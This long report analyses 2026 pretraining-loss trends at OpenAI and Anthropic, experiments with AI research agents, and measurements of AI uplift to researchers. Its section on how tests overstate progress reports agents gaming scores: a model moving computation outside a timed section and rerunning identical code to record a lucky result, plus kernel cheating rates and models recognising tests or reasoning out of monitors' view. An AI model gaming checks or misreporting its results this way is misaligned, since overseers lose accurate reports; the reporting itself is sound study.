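Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the figures for OpenAI's models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. OpenAI would go from 0.732 to Pachocki's 0.70–0.68 window in two and a half to four months at the newer rate, compared with one and a half to two and a half years at the older rate.

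These figures show that pretraining at OpenAI had not permanently stopped improving by 2025. They also partly support the 2024 reports of trouble there. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), points out that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all of the company's progress in that time came from post-training and reasoning.

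GPT-4.5 was the exception, with a loss of 0.876, but the gain was modest. Later models reached 0.732, so the floor for this text must be lower still, and GPT-4 was at least 0.178 above it. If Chinchilla's 30 per cent applied to that gap, ten times the compute should have cut GPT-4's loss by at least 0.053, even without better methods. GPT-4.5 cut it by only about 0.034. Chinchilla's exponents come from general text rather than OpenAI's code, and Karpathy's tenfold figure is an estimate, so the shortfall is only weak evidence that OpenAI's large run underperformed for reasons the company later fixed.

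In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter gw (2026) suggests that part of OpenAI's sudden improvement is delayed progress that would otherwise have been spread over 2024 and 2025. OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up its pretraining. After fixing its problems, it could apply the methods it had accumulated all at once and use the larger stock of chips it had bought in the meantime. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, which arrived around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Averaged over the four years, OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.06 a year, so the rate since February is less than three times the long-run average.

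The measurement may also exaggerate the change. OpenAI acknowledges that it used only a small amount of test text. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI, suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact and notes that recent models train on more code. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens. If the new tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, which raises the loss per token. Unless OpenAI corrected for this, the new tokens would have hidden some of the improvement after GPT-4 and made the flat stretch look flatter. They would not explain a large fall in loss among models that all use them.

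Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (2026), tested whether measuring perplexity on code rather than other text matters much. Across 19 open-weight models, perplexities on code, web text and miscellaneous material were strongly correlated, and the main result barely changed with the type of text used. This makes a purely code-related explanation less likely, although OpenAI's models may differ from open-weight ones.

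Even an accurate loss curve does not show how much the methods have improved. Raschka would like to see the same figures plotted against training compute, which would separate better methods from larger runs. The loss floor for OpenAI's code is also unknown, and the estimated gain in effective compute depends heavily on it. With the exponent from the Chinchilla formula, the fall from 0.904 for GPT-4o to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra would correspond to about 3 times the effective compute if the floor were zero, 17 times if it were 0.5, and 63 times if it were 0.6. The published losses are consistent with all three floors.

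### Anthropic's figures and objections

Anthropic responded on 4 December with its own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but describes three drawbacks to using it as a limit. Jared Kaplan is the company's chief science officer and a co-author of the 2020 Kaplan scaling rule.

The first drawback is that loss misses everything that reinforcement learning adds. The table sets it beside AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, using values that 机器之心 took from the charts:

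| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's strongest internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

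The two companies used different test texts, so Claude and GPT losses aren't comparable. Anthropic also tested Claude in its best internal configuration but OpenAI's models in their public configurations.

Reinforcement learning and related methods raised the score of OpenAI's models from 127 to 149 with almost no change in loss, while GPT-4.5's much more expensive pretraining added ten points to GPT-4o's score. A limit on loss set between those of GPT-4.5 and o3 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. The same table is also evidence that lower loss is useful, since ten points is about the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. GPT-4.5 looked poor because a cheaper method had just begun to produce larger gains.

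Anthropic's later models show gains from both pretraining and post-training within a few months. Fable 5.1 scored 4.7 points above Fable 5 with a loss only 0.002 lower, so most of that gain must have come after pretraining. Fable 5.2 gained another 4.8 points while its loss fell by 0.011, and better pretraining probably contributed more to this gain than to the previous one. These figures aren't enough to calculate the exact share from each source, because Anthropic may have changed its post-training for Fable 5.2 as well.

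Perplexity can also rank two models differently from an accuracy test, as *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves mathematically. Suppose each question in a quiz has two possible answers. One model gives the right answer a probability of 51 per cent on every question, so it gets them all right, yet its loss is 0.67. Another gives the right answer 99 per cent on nine questions out of ten and 40 per cent on the tenth. It gets a tenth of the questions wrong, but its loss is only 0.10.

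The second drawback Kaplan lists is that developers could easily make their loss look worse without weakening the finished product, by changing how training winds down near the end or training the network partly on another objective. Customers don't pay for low loss, so a company under a limit would have little reason to keep the measure accurate. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but could be arbitrarily capable.

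The third is that a cap on pretraining would push companies toward heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models, which Kaplan considers more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a badly designed reward in any of them can teach a model to chase scores. In the company's automated audits, the score for misaligned behavior (lower is better) was 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5, the smallest of four related models, and 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the largest. Kaplan calls this result preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognize that it was being tested. Models with stronger pretraining can also do more reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add capability scores, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research.

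### How fast pretraining is improving

Anthropic's curve does not have the sharp break that OpenAI's does. Its loss fell from 0.313 with Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 with Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.020 a year. By November, the company's best internal model had reached 0.225, which implies a drop of about 0.043 a year since April, roughly double the earlier rate. But this compares an unreleased model with a released one, and internal models are ahead of released ones. In August, Anthropic already had an internal model at 0.238, about the same loss as Fable 5.2, which was released later.

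METR also sees Anthropic's loss falling faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than OpenAI's. It thinks this is partly because OpenAI's loss had been fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling. The Swedish news site Techkoll's report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) says that OpenAI's loss has been falling four to ten times as fast as before, depending on how the trend is fitted, yet general capability scores show no matching break. Three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, such as extended reasoning. A model can improve at this while its loss stays the same, and the balance between predicting text and using long outputs has varied among OpenAI's models.

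That fits the earlier period too. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that frontier capability scores began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. OpenAI's pretraining loss was nearly flat during that period, so pretraining and capability can evidently change pace at different times.

Each further reduction in loss gets harder as loss approaches its floor, so a steady fall is more impressive than it looks. If the scaling curve holds, Anthropic has had to increase effective compute by a larger factor each year to keep its loss falling by 0.02 a year. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms and thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run above 10²⁶ FLOP. That developer would still need a lot of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

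The evidence from 2026 contradicts the claim that loss has stopped falling, and gives little support to the claim that lower loss is useless. It doesn't settle whether data is a limit, because nobody outside the companies knows how much of their training text is new, repeated or synthetic. It also doesn't establish that AI caused the improvement, since the loss curves so far are compatible with human researchers having made most of the improvements. Pachocki thinks an "avalanche" of fundamental pretraining advances could arrive as soon as 2027, and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that he expects AI to contribute to them.

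### What a wall would do to the loop

The effect of a wall on the research loop would depend on its cause. A company working with a fixed set of chips doesn't need ever larger training budgets, so a shortage of money for bigger runs would leave its software loop mostly unaffected. A breakdown of the scaling curve would do more damage, because a gain in efficiency moves a model along the same curve as a gain in compute. If more effective compute stopped lowering the loss, better training methods would let the company match its existing models with less compute, which would still give it more AI researchers, but not much smarter ones.

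A shortage of text lies between these cases. It would make methods that save compute somewhat less valuable and methods that learn more from each token more valuable. An automated laboratory could shift its effort to the second kind, and *Pre-training under infinite compute* suggests that it could find improvements there. Testing those methods takes more passes over the data and more models, and a laboratory with fixed chips would have to take the extra compute from other experiments.

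Research could also move to post-training, and Ivanov's study gives a rough idea of how much progress that might preserve. Among the 19 public models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, capability at a fixed perplexity rose by 6.9 ECI points a year. The frontier of such models rose by 13.3 points a year, so holding pretraining loss constant left about 52 per cent of the pace (confidence interval 35 to 75 per cent). Ivanov is unsure whether this would transfer to the leading companies. The figure also reflects a period when everyone could pursue pretraining. If it were blocked, companies would put more people and chips into post-training and might do better, unless the easy gains there ran out first.

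Halving the pace could still determine whether research accelerates. Cunningham and colleagues estimated the product r × m × n at about 0.56, and a self-sustaining loop needs 1. If a wall halved the capability gained from each doubling of efficiency and changed nothing else, the product would fall to 0.28. New post-training methods would have to make up the difference.

Some post-training gains can happen only once. Suppose reinforcement learning uses 5 per cent of a company's training compute. The company can increase that share 20-fold by diverting all its other training compute, but after that, compute for reinforcement learning can grow no faster than the total supply of chips. Progress during the shift may look like a new trend even though it comes partly from reallocating compute. Further gains on fixed hardware would have to come from more efficient reinforcement learning, better practice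 problems or better graders.

AI systems already produce many of those practice problems, so a wall in pretraining might move the loop towards work they are good at. The wall would also narrow what the loop improves. Reinforcement learning is hard to apply where no computer can check the answer, such as when choosing which research question is worth a month of compute. Pretraining improves a model across everything people write about, including subjects nobody has built a grader for.

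## What experiments with AI research agents show

Tests in which an AI agent works alone can separate AI's contribution to better training from that of human researchers, which published loss curves can't do. An agent is a model running in a loop with tools, so it can write code, run it, read the result and try again. In a typical test, the agent gets a fixed budget and a program that trains a small model, and it tries to improve a score such as training time. Researchers then compare its result with what people achieved on the same program. For the research loop, the size of the gain matters less than whether it carries over to larger models and whether the agent can keep finding more gains.

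### Anthropic's training-speed test

The steepest rise is in Anthropic's test of how much faster AI models can make a small training program run. The average speed-up went from about 3x in May 2025 to about 52x in April 2026. In between, Anthropic measured 16.5x for Opus 4.5 and 34x for Opus 4.6. Claude Mythos 5 later reached about 70x, according to Data Science Dojo, a data-science education company.

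Speed-ups aren't proportional to effort, so the four to eight hours a skilled person needs to reach 4x can't be scaled up to estimate the work behind 52x. In a similar test, Anthropic asks Claude for a faster kernel. It equates a 4x speed-up there with one hour of expert work, 200x with eight hours and 300x with forty, so going from 200x to 300x takes 32 more hours, four times as long as reaching 200x. For the training program, Anthropic's published scale stops at 4x, and nobody outside the company can tell how much human work 52x represents.

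The kernel scores also depended on the harness, the code around a model that supplies its instructions, tools and memory. Opus 4.6 reached 190x with Anthropic's standard harness and 427x with an experimental one. The newer Mythos Preview reached 399x with the standard harness. Part of what looks like a model's research ability therefore comes from ordinary software, which people or other agents can rewrite.

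Anthropic stopped relying on these tests once its models had beaten the best human scores on many of them. It did not run them for Claude Mythos 5.1, and judged from daily use that the model was not close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones. A model that fails such a test probably can't speed up research much, but passing requires doing only one part of a researcher's job.

### Gains that carried over to larger models

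The first well-known case of AI improving frontier training was Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, in 2025. Gemini models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score them, and the best versions become the starting points for the next round. Cunningham and Shetty note that AlphaEvolve made a kernel used in training Gemini 23 per cent faster and found a better way to schedule jobs, which recovered 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide compute. The faster kernel cut Gemini's training time by about 1 per cent.

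Those savings came at full scale, so there is no doubt that they carry over to it. They also illustrate Amdahl's law. If a 23 per cent speed-up of the kernel saved 1 per cent of total training time, the kernel took only about 5 per cent of that time, and even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved no more than that 5 per cent.

Andrej Karpathy's March 2026 autoresearch project used an AI agent to try to improve the training method itself. The agent edited Karpathy's nanochat code, trained a network for about five minutes on one H100 chip, kept the change if the loss fell, and repeated. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent ran about 700 experiments in two days.

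About 20 of the changes the agent tried on a 12-layer network worked and could be combined, according to Latent Space's *Autoresearch* (2026). They also worked on a 24-layer network, where they cut the time needed to match GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80, a compute multiplier of about 1.12x. Doubling training efficiency would take six gains of that size.

The changes carried over to a model twice as deep, which is evidence against the suspicion that agents only find quirks of tiny models, but frontier models are far larger. Karpathy called the changes "real" but not yet groundbreaking research. Cunningham and Shetty describe them as mostly adjustments to the constants of known methods. One kind of change was a new random seed, which affects only the luck of a run, so some of the measured gain may be noise.

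Results can also fail to carry over. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude agents looked for ways to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. They were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of compute. Their method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

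### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun has a much stronger human baseline than these tests, because people have competed in it for two years. Contestants use eight H100 chips to train a 124-million-parameter network on web text until its loss falls to 3.28. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up.

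METR sorted the records by where their ideas came from. The total is the product of three factors: 6.7x from techniques taken directly from papers and software libraries, 3.0x from adaptations of existing work, and 1.6x from new inventions. One of the inventions was Muon, a rule for adjusting a network's parameters that cut training time by 21 per cent. Developers have since used it in models as large as the trillion-parameter Kimi K2, so research on tiny models can produce methods that work at the frontier.

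The official history lists four of the records as joint work by an AI system and a human partner. Cunningham and Shetty put the gains from two of them at about 1.2 and 0.9 per cent. Another system found that the compiled code had been ignoring one of its settings, a bug people had missed for months. METR rated all four contributions as shallow or moderate, but many recent human records are no deeper, and four cases are too few for a comparison. The teams didn't disclose how much compute their systems used.

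In a separate track of the speedrun, contestants can change only the optimiser (the rule that adjusts the parameters) and related settings, and they try to reach the target loss in the fewest training steps. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), by the AI company Prime Intellect, describes two weeks of attempts by agents running on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents made about 10,000 training runs and used about 14,000 chip-hours. The Opus agent reached the target in 2,930 steps, 2 per cent fewer than the best human result of 2,990.

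The agents depended on methods that people were publishing during those two weeks. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, neither agent could beat the starting program. The company's staff also stepped in about 100 times, mostly to check on progress but sometimes to enforce the rules or restart an agent.

Prime Intellect removed the internet connection for a larger experiment in August 2026. Its paper, *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, covers 153 runs with 18 models, and each run used eight Nvidia H200 chips. The agents started from a program that needed 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600.

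| Model | Gap closed after one day | Gap closed by the end | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 41% | 82% | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | 54% | 2.9 days |
| Kimi K3 | 24% | 52% | 3.6 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16% | 39% | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19% | 36% | 6.1 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 8% | 8% | 1.1 days |

Each row shows the best of several attempts, usually at least three. Two attempts by the same model typically differed by 54 steps after a day, or 8 per cent of the gap, so the order of Opus 5 and Kimi K3 is weak evidence of which is better. The difference between Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 is far too large to be due to luck.

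Nearly all the models came up with the same ideas, and none invented a fundamentally new method. The stronger models made more progress because they ran better experiments. They repeated borderline tests before giving up on an idea, and they retried failed ideas after the rest of the program had changed. When Fable 5 could no longer find single changes that helped, it tested pairs of changes that each did harm alone but helped together. Many agents measured the random variation between runs themselves, and some discovered that results vary even between runs with the same seed. Comparing two methods on a shared seed let them detect smaller improvements without using more compute.

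Prime Intellect's tests bear on the dispute about scarce experiment compute. Fable 5 and Opus 5 led even when every model got the same number of experiments, so better models do learn more from each one. The models still couldn't replace experiments with theory. Kimi K3 used a small simulation to design a mathematically cleaner version of one step in Muon, but this version made the loss slightly worse in actual training.

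### Comparing agents and people by cost

METR's "expenditure horizon" is meant to show whether a company should spend its next thousand dollars on agents or on staff, which a percentage of the human record can't show. It is the budget at which an agent and a group of people, each given that amount, would improve a program equally. Below that budget the agent achieves more, and above it the people do.

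METR estimated the human labour needed to improve the speedrun record by interviewing two prolific contributors about six of their records. Those records took an average of 24 hours each and together saved 9.8 per cent of training time, or about 14 hours of work per percentage point. After also considering a second estimate based on an AI system's reading of the code, METR settled on 16 hours per percentage point, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. The cost stayed surprisingly steady as the record fell from three minutes to a minute and a half.

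METR gave six models up to $10,000 and five days each to improve on a March 2026 record of about 86 seconds. Staff then re-ran the resulting programs many times to remove lucky results, and the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared. Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5 per cent and GPT-5.5 about 1 per cent, which gave them expenditure horizons of $3,300 and $2,300. People spending $10,000 would have gained about 4 per cent at METR's estimated rate.

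Those horizons are small compared with the roughly $250,000 worth of work that METR estimates people have put into the speedrun, but the dollar figures are very uncertain. Opus 4.8's horizon rises to $14,400 if a 1 per cent gain costs people $10,000, and falls to $120 if it costs them $1,000. METR's estimate of the human work is probably too low, because it leaves out most of the time that contributors spent thinking and talking about ideas, which one of them put at about 500 hours in a year. The comparison also includes the cost of chips for agents, which was 70 to 90 per cent of their total in most runs, but only the cost of labour for people.

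The speedrun's maintainer reviewed the changes and judged about 70 per cent of the ideas good enough to adopt. The best was GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data, which the agent found by examining the timing of each training step. Most of the others were "fiddling with knobs", in the maintainer's words, and less useful for training other models.

### Why agents' gains flatten

The idea of a horizon assumes that agents run out of improvements sooner than people do. The apple-picking model of Cunningham and Shetty puts this into a formula. People can reach all the apples, or possible improvements, while an agent can reach only a share λ, though it may pick those faster and more cheaply:

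apples remaining = λ × e^(−hH − aA) + (1 − λ) × e^(−hH)

H and A are the amounts spent on people and agents, and h and a are the rates at which people and agents find apples. The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick. The second covers the high apples, which only people can reach, so it leaves out spending on agents.

Suppose an agent can reach 30 per cent of the apples and finds them ten times as fast per dollar as people do (h = 0.1 and a = 1, with spending in thousands of dollars):

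| Amount spent | Picked by the agent alone | Picked by people alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 19% | 10% |
| $2,000 | 26% | 18% |
| $3,000 | 29% | 26% |
| $5,000 | 30% | 39% |
| $10,000 | 30% | 63% |

The agent picks more apples than people do for the same money until spending reaches about $3,400, its expenditure horizon. Running it a second time achieves almost nothing, because it has already picked nearly all the apples it can reach. The best way to spend $10,000 is to give the agent the first $1,350 and people the rest. Together they pick 67 per cent of the apples, compared with 63 per cent for people alone. The agent provides a one-time gain, after which people pick the same percentage of the remaining apples per dollar as before.

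A stronger model raises λ and starts another growth spurt. Cunningham and Shetty expect this spurt to be small in pretraining, where testing a change at scale is expensive, and larger in prompts and harnesses.

Evidence from 2024 fits the model. On RE-Bench, a set of seven AI research tasks, the best agents scored four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored slightly higher when both had eight. More recent results fit the model less well. In METR's tests, the newer models' gains kept growing with each doubling of the budget, into the thousands of dollars. Fable 5 made about half of its progress after the first day. The gains may still have a ceiling, but it takes longer to reach, and a short test could miss the later gains.

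The model also leaves out how people and agents help each other. A human discovery such as the Muon optimizer creates new settings for agents to tune, and so new easy improvements for them to find. A person working with an agent may also find improvements that neither would find alone.

### How the tests can overstate progress

An agent's training data may have included the improvements it is asked to find. METR started some runs from a speedrun record of about five minutes and found that the agents' training data had included material about later improvements. Starting from the newest record reduces this problem, but earlier agents have already found some of the easy gains by then. METR's main starting point already contained at least one contribution from AI. AI companies could also have trained their models on the speedrun itself, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has disclosed whether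 it did.

All these tasks also come with a score that a computer can calculate quickly. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, found that AI systems improve themselves most where a reliable check exists, such as running code or verifying a proof, and least where they must judge their own work. Nearly all the papers study improvement against a fixed external standard and do not address how to choose that standard.

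Agents have done much worse on research tasks that lack a ready-made score. In one experiment, frontier agents had six days and thousands of dollars of compute to answer the research questions behind two unpublished conference papers. They completed all the engineering but made little progress on the questions, and the original researchers rejected both of the agents' papers. The agents misjudged what counted as a publishable result and did not abandon approaches that weren't working.

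Agents can also cheat to improve a numerical score. In Anthropic's training-speed test, Mythos Preview once moved the computation into a function that ran outside the timed part, so the timer measured almost nothing. Anthropic excluded such attempts. A subtler problem is repeating a test until chance produces a good score. While optimising a program for an Anthropic employee, the same model ran about 160 extra experiments, most of them on identical code, and recorded an unusually fast run as a new best. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress in METR's raw results for much the same reason, and few published claims get a check as thorough as METR's.

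Selective reporting can also make agents look more successful than they are. A public leaderboard contains only attempts that beat the record, and a company has more reason to announce a faster kernel than a month of failed runs. AlphaEvolve's results were real, but without a list of the problems it failed on, it is hard to tell from them how often an agent succeeds.

### How the tests can understate progress

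Most of the experiments gave agents little computing power compared with what AI companies can use. OpenAI's version of the speedrun test gives a model one H100 chip for less than a day, and Anthropic's training-speed test uses ordinary processors, as Prime Intellect points out. In NanoGPT-Bench, agents recovered less than 10 per cent of the progress humans had made in five months, but they had only about 2.7 days on eight chips. A company that let hundreds of agents share their results for months might get much further, though under the apple-picking model, extra copies of the same agent would add little.

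Published results also go out of date quickly. The two best models METR tested, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, closed 39 and 8 per cent of the gap in Prime Intellect's August test, while Fable 5 closed 82 per cent. The speedruns differ too much to convert this result into a new expenditure horizon, but Fable 5's would very likely be longer.

Some failures have little to do with research ability. In Karpathy's project, GPT-5.4 did not follow an instruction to keep looping, while Opus 4.6 ran for more than 12 hours. In Prime Intellect's May experiment, Claude repeatedly declared its work finished and waited for a person, which left it idle for about 22 hours of its first session. A better harness can fix problems like these, and a research agent could be assigned to write one.

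### An agent that rewrites a research agent

AIDE², a system from the company Weco AI, automates this work on the harness. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, put one research agent inside another's experiment. The inner agent edits programs to raise their scores, and the outer agent edits the inner agent. Each round has four steps:

1. The outer agent reads the code and results of earlier versions and proposes a rewrite of the best one so far.
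2. The new version works on a set of tasks in machine learning, algorithm design and harness engineering. Each task has a fixed dollar budget that covers both the model's output and the experiments.
3. The system grades its solutions on data that the inner agent never sees.
4. If the average grade beats the previous best, the outer agent builds on the new version from then on.

Only the harness changes between versions. The inner agent always runs on Gemini 3 Flash and the outer agent on Claude Opus 4.7, and neither model receives further training. Every version has the same budget, so a higher grade means the agent uses its money better.

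Over eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the system accepted seven, which raised the inner agent's grade from 0.703 to 0.778. A research agent that Weco's engineers developed over two years scored 0.749. The inner agent started as a deliberately simplified version of an older Weco agent, and about 60 per cent of its gain only brought it level with the engineers' version. Two repeat runs also produced improvements, with two and four accepted rewrites.

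Srikanth and colleagues then tested the agents on four benchmarks they hadn't used to choose the rewrites. Three were related to the original tasks: programming-contest puzzles, data-science competitions and improvements to research code. The fourth, improving a physics-based weather model, was unlike any of the original tasks. The final agent matched or beat the engineers' version on all four, but an earlier version, from step 47, did better than the final one on the data-science and weather tests.

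The accepted changes were sensible engineering. The original agent always refined its highest-scoring program and could get stuck on one approach. The final agent develops solutions in five styles, and every five steps it tries to improve the best program in a different style. It also gives the model a short summary of past attempts instead of the full history, which cut prompt length by a factor of about 7 on one benchmark and about 50 on two others. Shorter prompts cost less, so the same budget can pay for more attempts.

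Selecting agents by their scores could have made them better at cheating. Srikanth and colleagues checked for this on a separate set of kernel tasks by testing whether each speed-up persisted when the kernel was used in a real training program. The cheating rate fell from 55 per cent for the original agent to 32 per cent for the final one, compared with 39 per cent for the engineers' version. With only 38 cases, the gap between the last two figures is just three cases, but the drop from the original agent is larger and gives no sign that the search rewarded cheating.

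### Whether the improved agent was a better improver

None of this shows acceleration, because the engineers' version had been the outer agent throughout. To test whether the improved agent was also better at improving agents, Srikanth and colleagues ran what they call an "ignition test". They made the version from step 47 the outer agent and compared it with the engineers' version in the same role. Both started from the same inner agent and made three separate runs of 50 steps.

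The improved agent's runs ended with an average grade of 0.780, compared with 0.782 for the engineers' version. The improved agent got close to its final level after about 20 steps, while the engineers' version took about 40, so the improved agent may work faster. Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive because each version had three runs and the runs differed widely. More runs would have cost too much.

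The test shows that the improved agent could take over the outer role without any obvious loss, so the loop can run on an agent it produced. But the original run and both sides of the ignition test all finished near 0.78. That may be about as much as any harness can get out of Gemini 3 Flash on these tasks, in which case even a much better improver would have found little further improvement. A stronger underlying model could raise the limit, but AIDE² doesn't train one. In an AI company's research loop, a discovery has to still work in a large training run before the next generation of agents can benefit from it, and AIDE² leaves out that slow and expensive step.

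## How much AI speeds up researchers

People at AI companies still choose the projects and steer the agents, so the pace of the research loop depends partly on how much more those people get done with AI than without it, a gain researchers call uplift. The strongest evidence comes from trials that randomise when people are allowed to use AI. Surveys and usage records cover more people and newer models, but they often measure something other than useful research.

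### METR's trials

Between February and June 2025, METR paid 16 experienced programmers to work on open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code. The programmers listed real jobs, such as bugs to fix, and a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI for each one. When they could, most chose Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports the results for 246 jobs, which took two hours on average.

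The programmers took 19 per cent longer to finish jobs when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 per cent. Among outside experts, machine-learning specialists forecast a saving of 38 per cent and economists 39 per cent.

The programmers accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. They lost more time on the kinds of task they knew best. But Becker and colleagues say AI might well help on new projects or in unfamiliar code.

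Those models are long out of date, but the trial still shows why other measures need to be interpreted with care. Participants misjudged AI's effect on their own speed by about 40 percentage points. With AI, they also wrote 47 per cent more lines of code for each hour they had expected a job to take, even though the work took longer.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. With AI, the returning programmers took 18 per cent less time, with a confidence interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. The new ones took 4 per cent less, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more, so both results are consistent with no effect.

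METR (2026) nevertheless believes that AI had probably begun to speed programmers up, though it calls its data unreliable. Many programmers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI helps most, which probably made the measured speed-up too small. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and some participants ran several agents at once, which made their hours hard to record.

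A newer study design doesn't require anyone to give up AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of their own working time to make the same fine-tuning script (a program that further trains an already trained model) run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8x.

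That figure compares two models, so the uplift over working without AI would be larger if Opus 4.6 helped at all. On the other hand, the task had a numerical score to improve, and agents do best on such tasks. The pilot counted only hours of human attention, so it doesn't show how much sooner a project would finish if people also had to wait for experiments.

### What people report

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including 87 software engineers and 71 researchers. It asked separately about speed, meaning how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI, and value, meaning how much more useful the person's work has become. A researcher who has AI build an interactive chart in ten minutes instead of two days gains a lot of speed, but very little value if the project didn't need the chart.

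The median respondent reported a 3x gain in speed, while the median gains in value ranged from 1.4x to 2x across three questions. On one of those questions, respondents estimated that their gain in March 2025 had been 1.3x, although METR's first trial was measuring a slowdown among experienced programmers at about that time. They expected a gain of 2.5x by March 2027.

METR gives reasons to think even the value figures are too high. Its own employees, who know about the trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could check the public output of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed responded, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented.

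Anthropic's staff have reported larger gains. In March 2026, the company polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median respondent estimated producing about 4x as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. The question covered only the kinds of project they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude unneeded work such as extra charts. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question. METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys compare how long their current tasks would take with and without AI, even though they would have chosen different tasks without it.

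METR had already criticised an earlier staff survey in its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It found that the results gave little evidence about risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and people are poor at judging their own uplift. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". The poll about Mythos Preview was much larger, but a larger sample doesn't help if most respondents misjudge their uplift in the same way.

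### What usage records count

Company records show that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the lines of code merged into production at Anthropic. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90 per cent or more when they include scripts and experimental code. Neither figure measures how much AI speeds up researchers, because people may still spend most of their time deciding what the code should do and checking it.

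Output per person is a closer measure of the speedup. The amount of code merged per engineer per day at Anthropic was steady from 2021 to 2024, then rose to eight times that level by the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic says this "almost certainly" overstates the productivity gain. People also use Claude for jobs they would otherwise have skipped. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. The fixes made the product more reliable, but they didn't save four years of salary, because the company would never have assigned anyone to the job.

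Estimates of time saved have the same weakness. METR (2026) had a language model read records of coding sessions by seven of METR's technical staff and estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. The estimated savings ranged from 1.5x to 13x, which METR treats as a loose upper limit on uplift. Epoch AI used a similar method on public code from 41 core contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It estimated that on 8 per cent of their working days in the second quarter of 2026, they produced work that would have taken more than 24 hours without AI. That was up from 2 per cent a year earlier, but nobody would have tried to build so much without AI.

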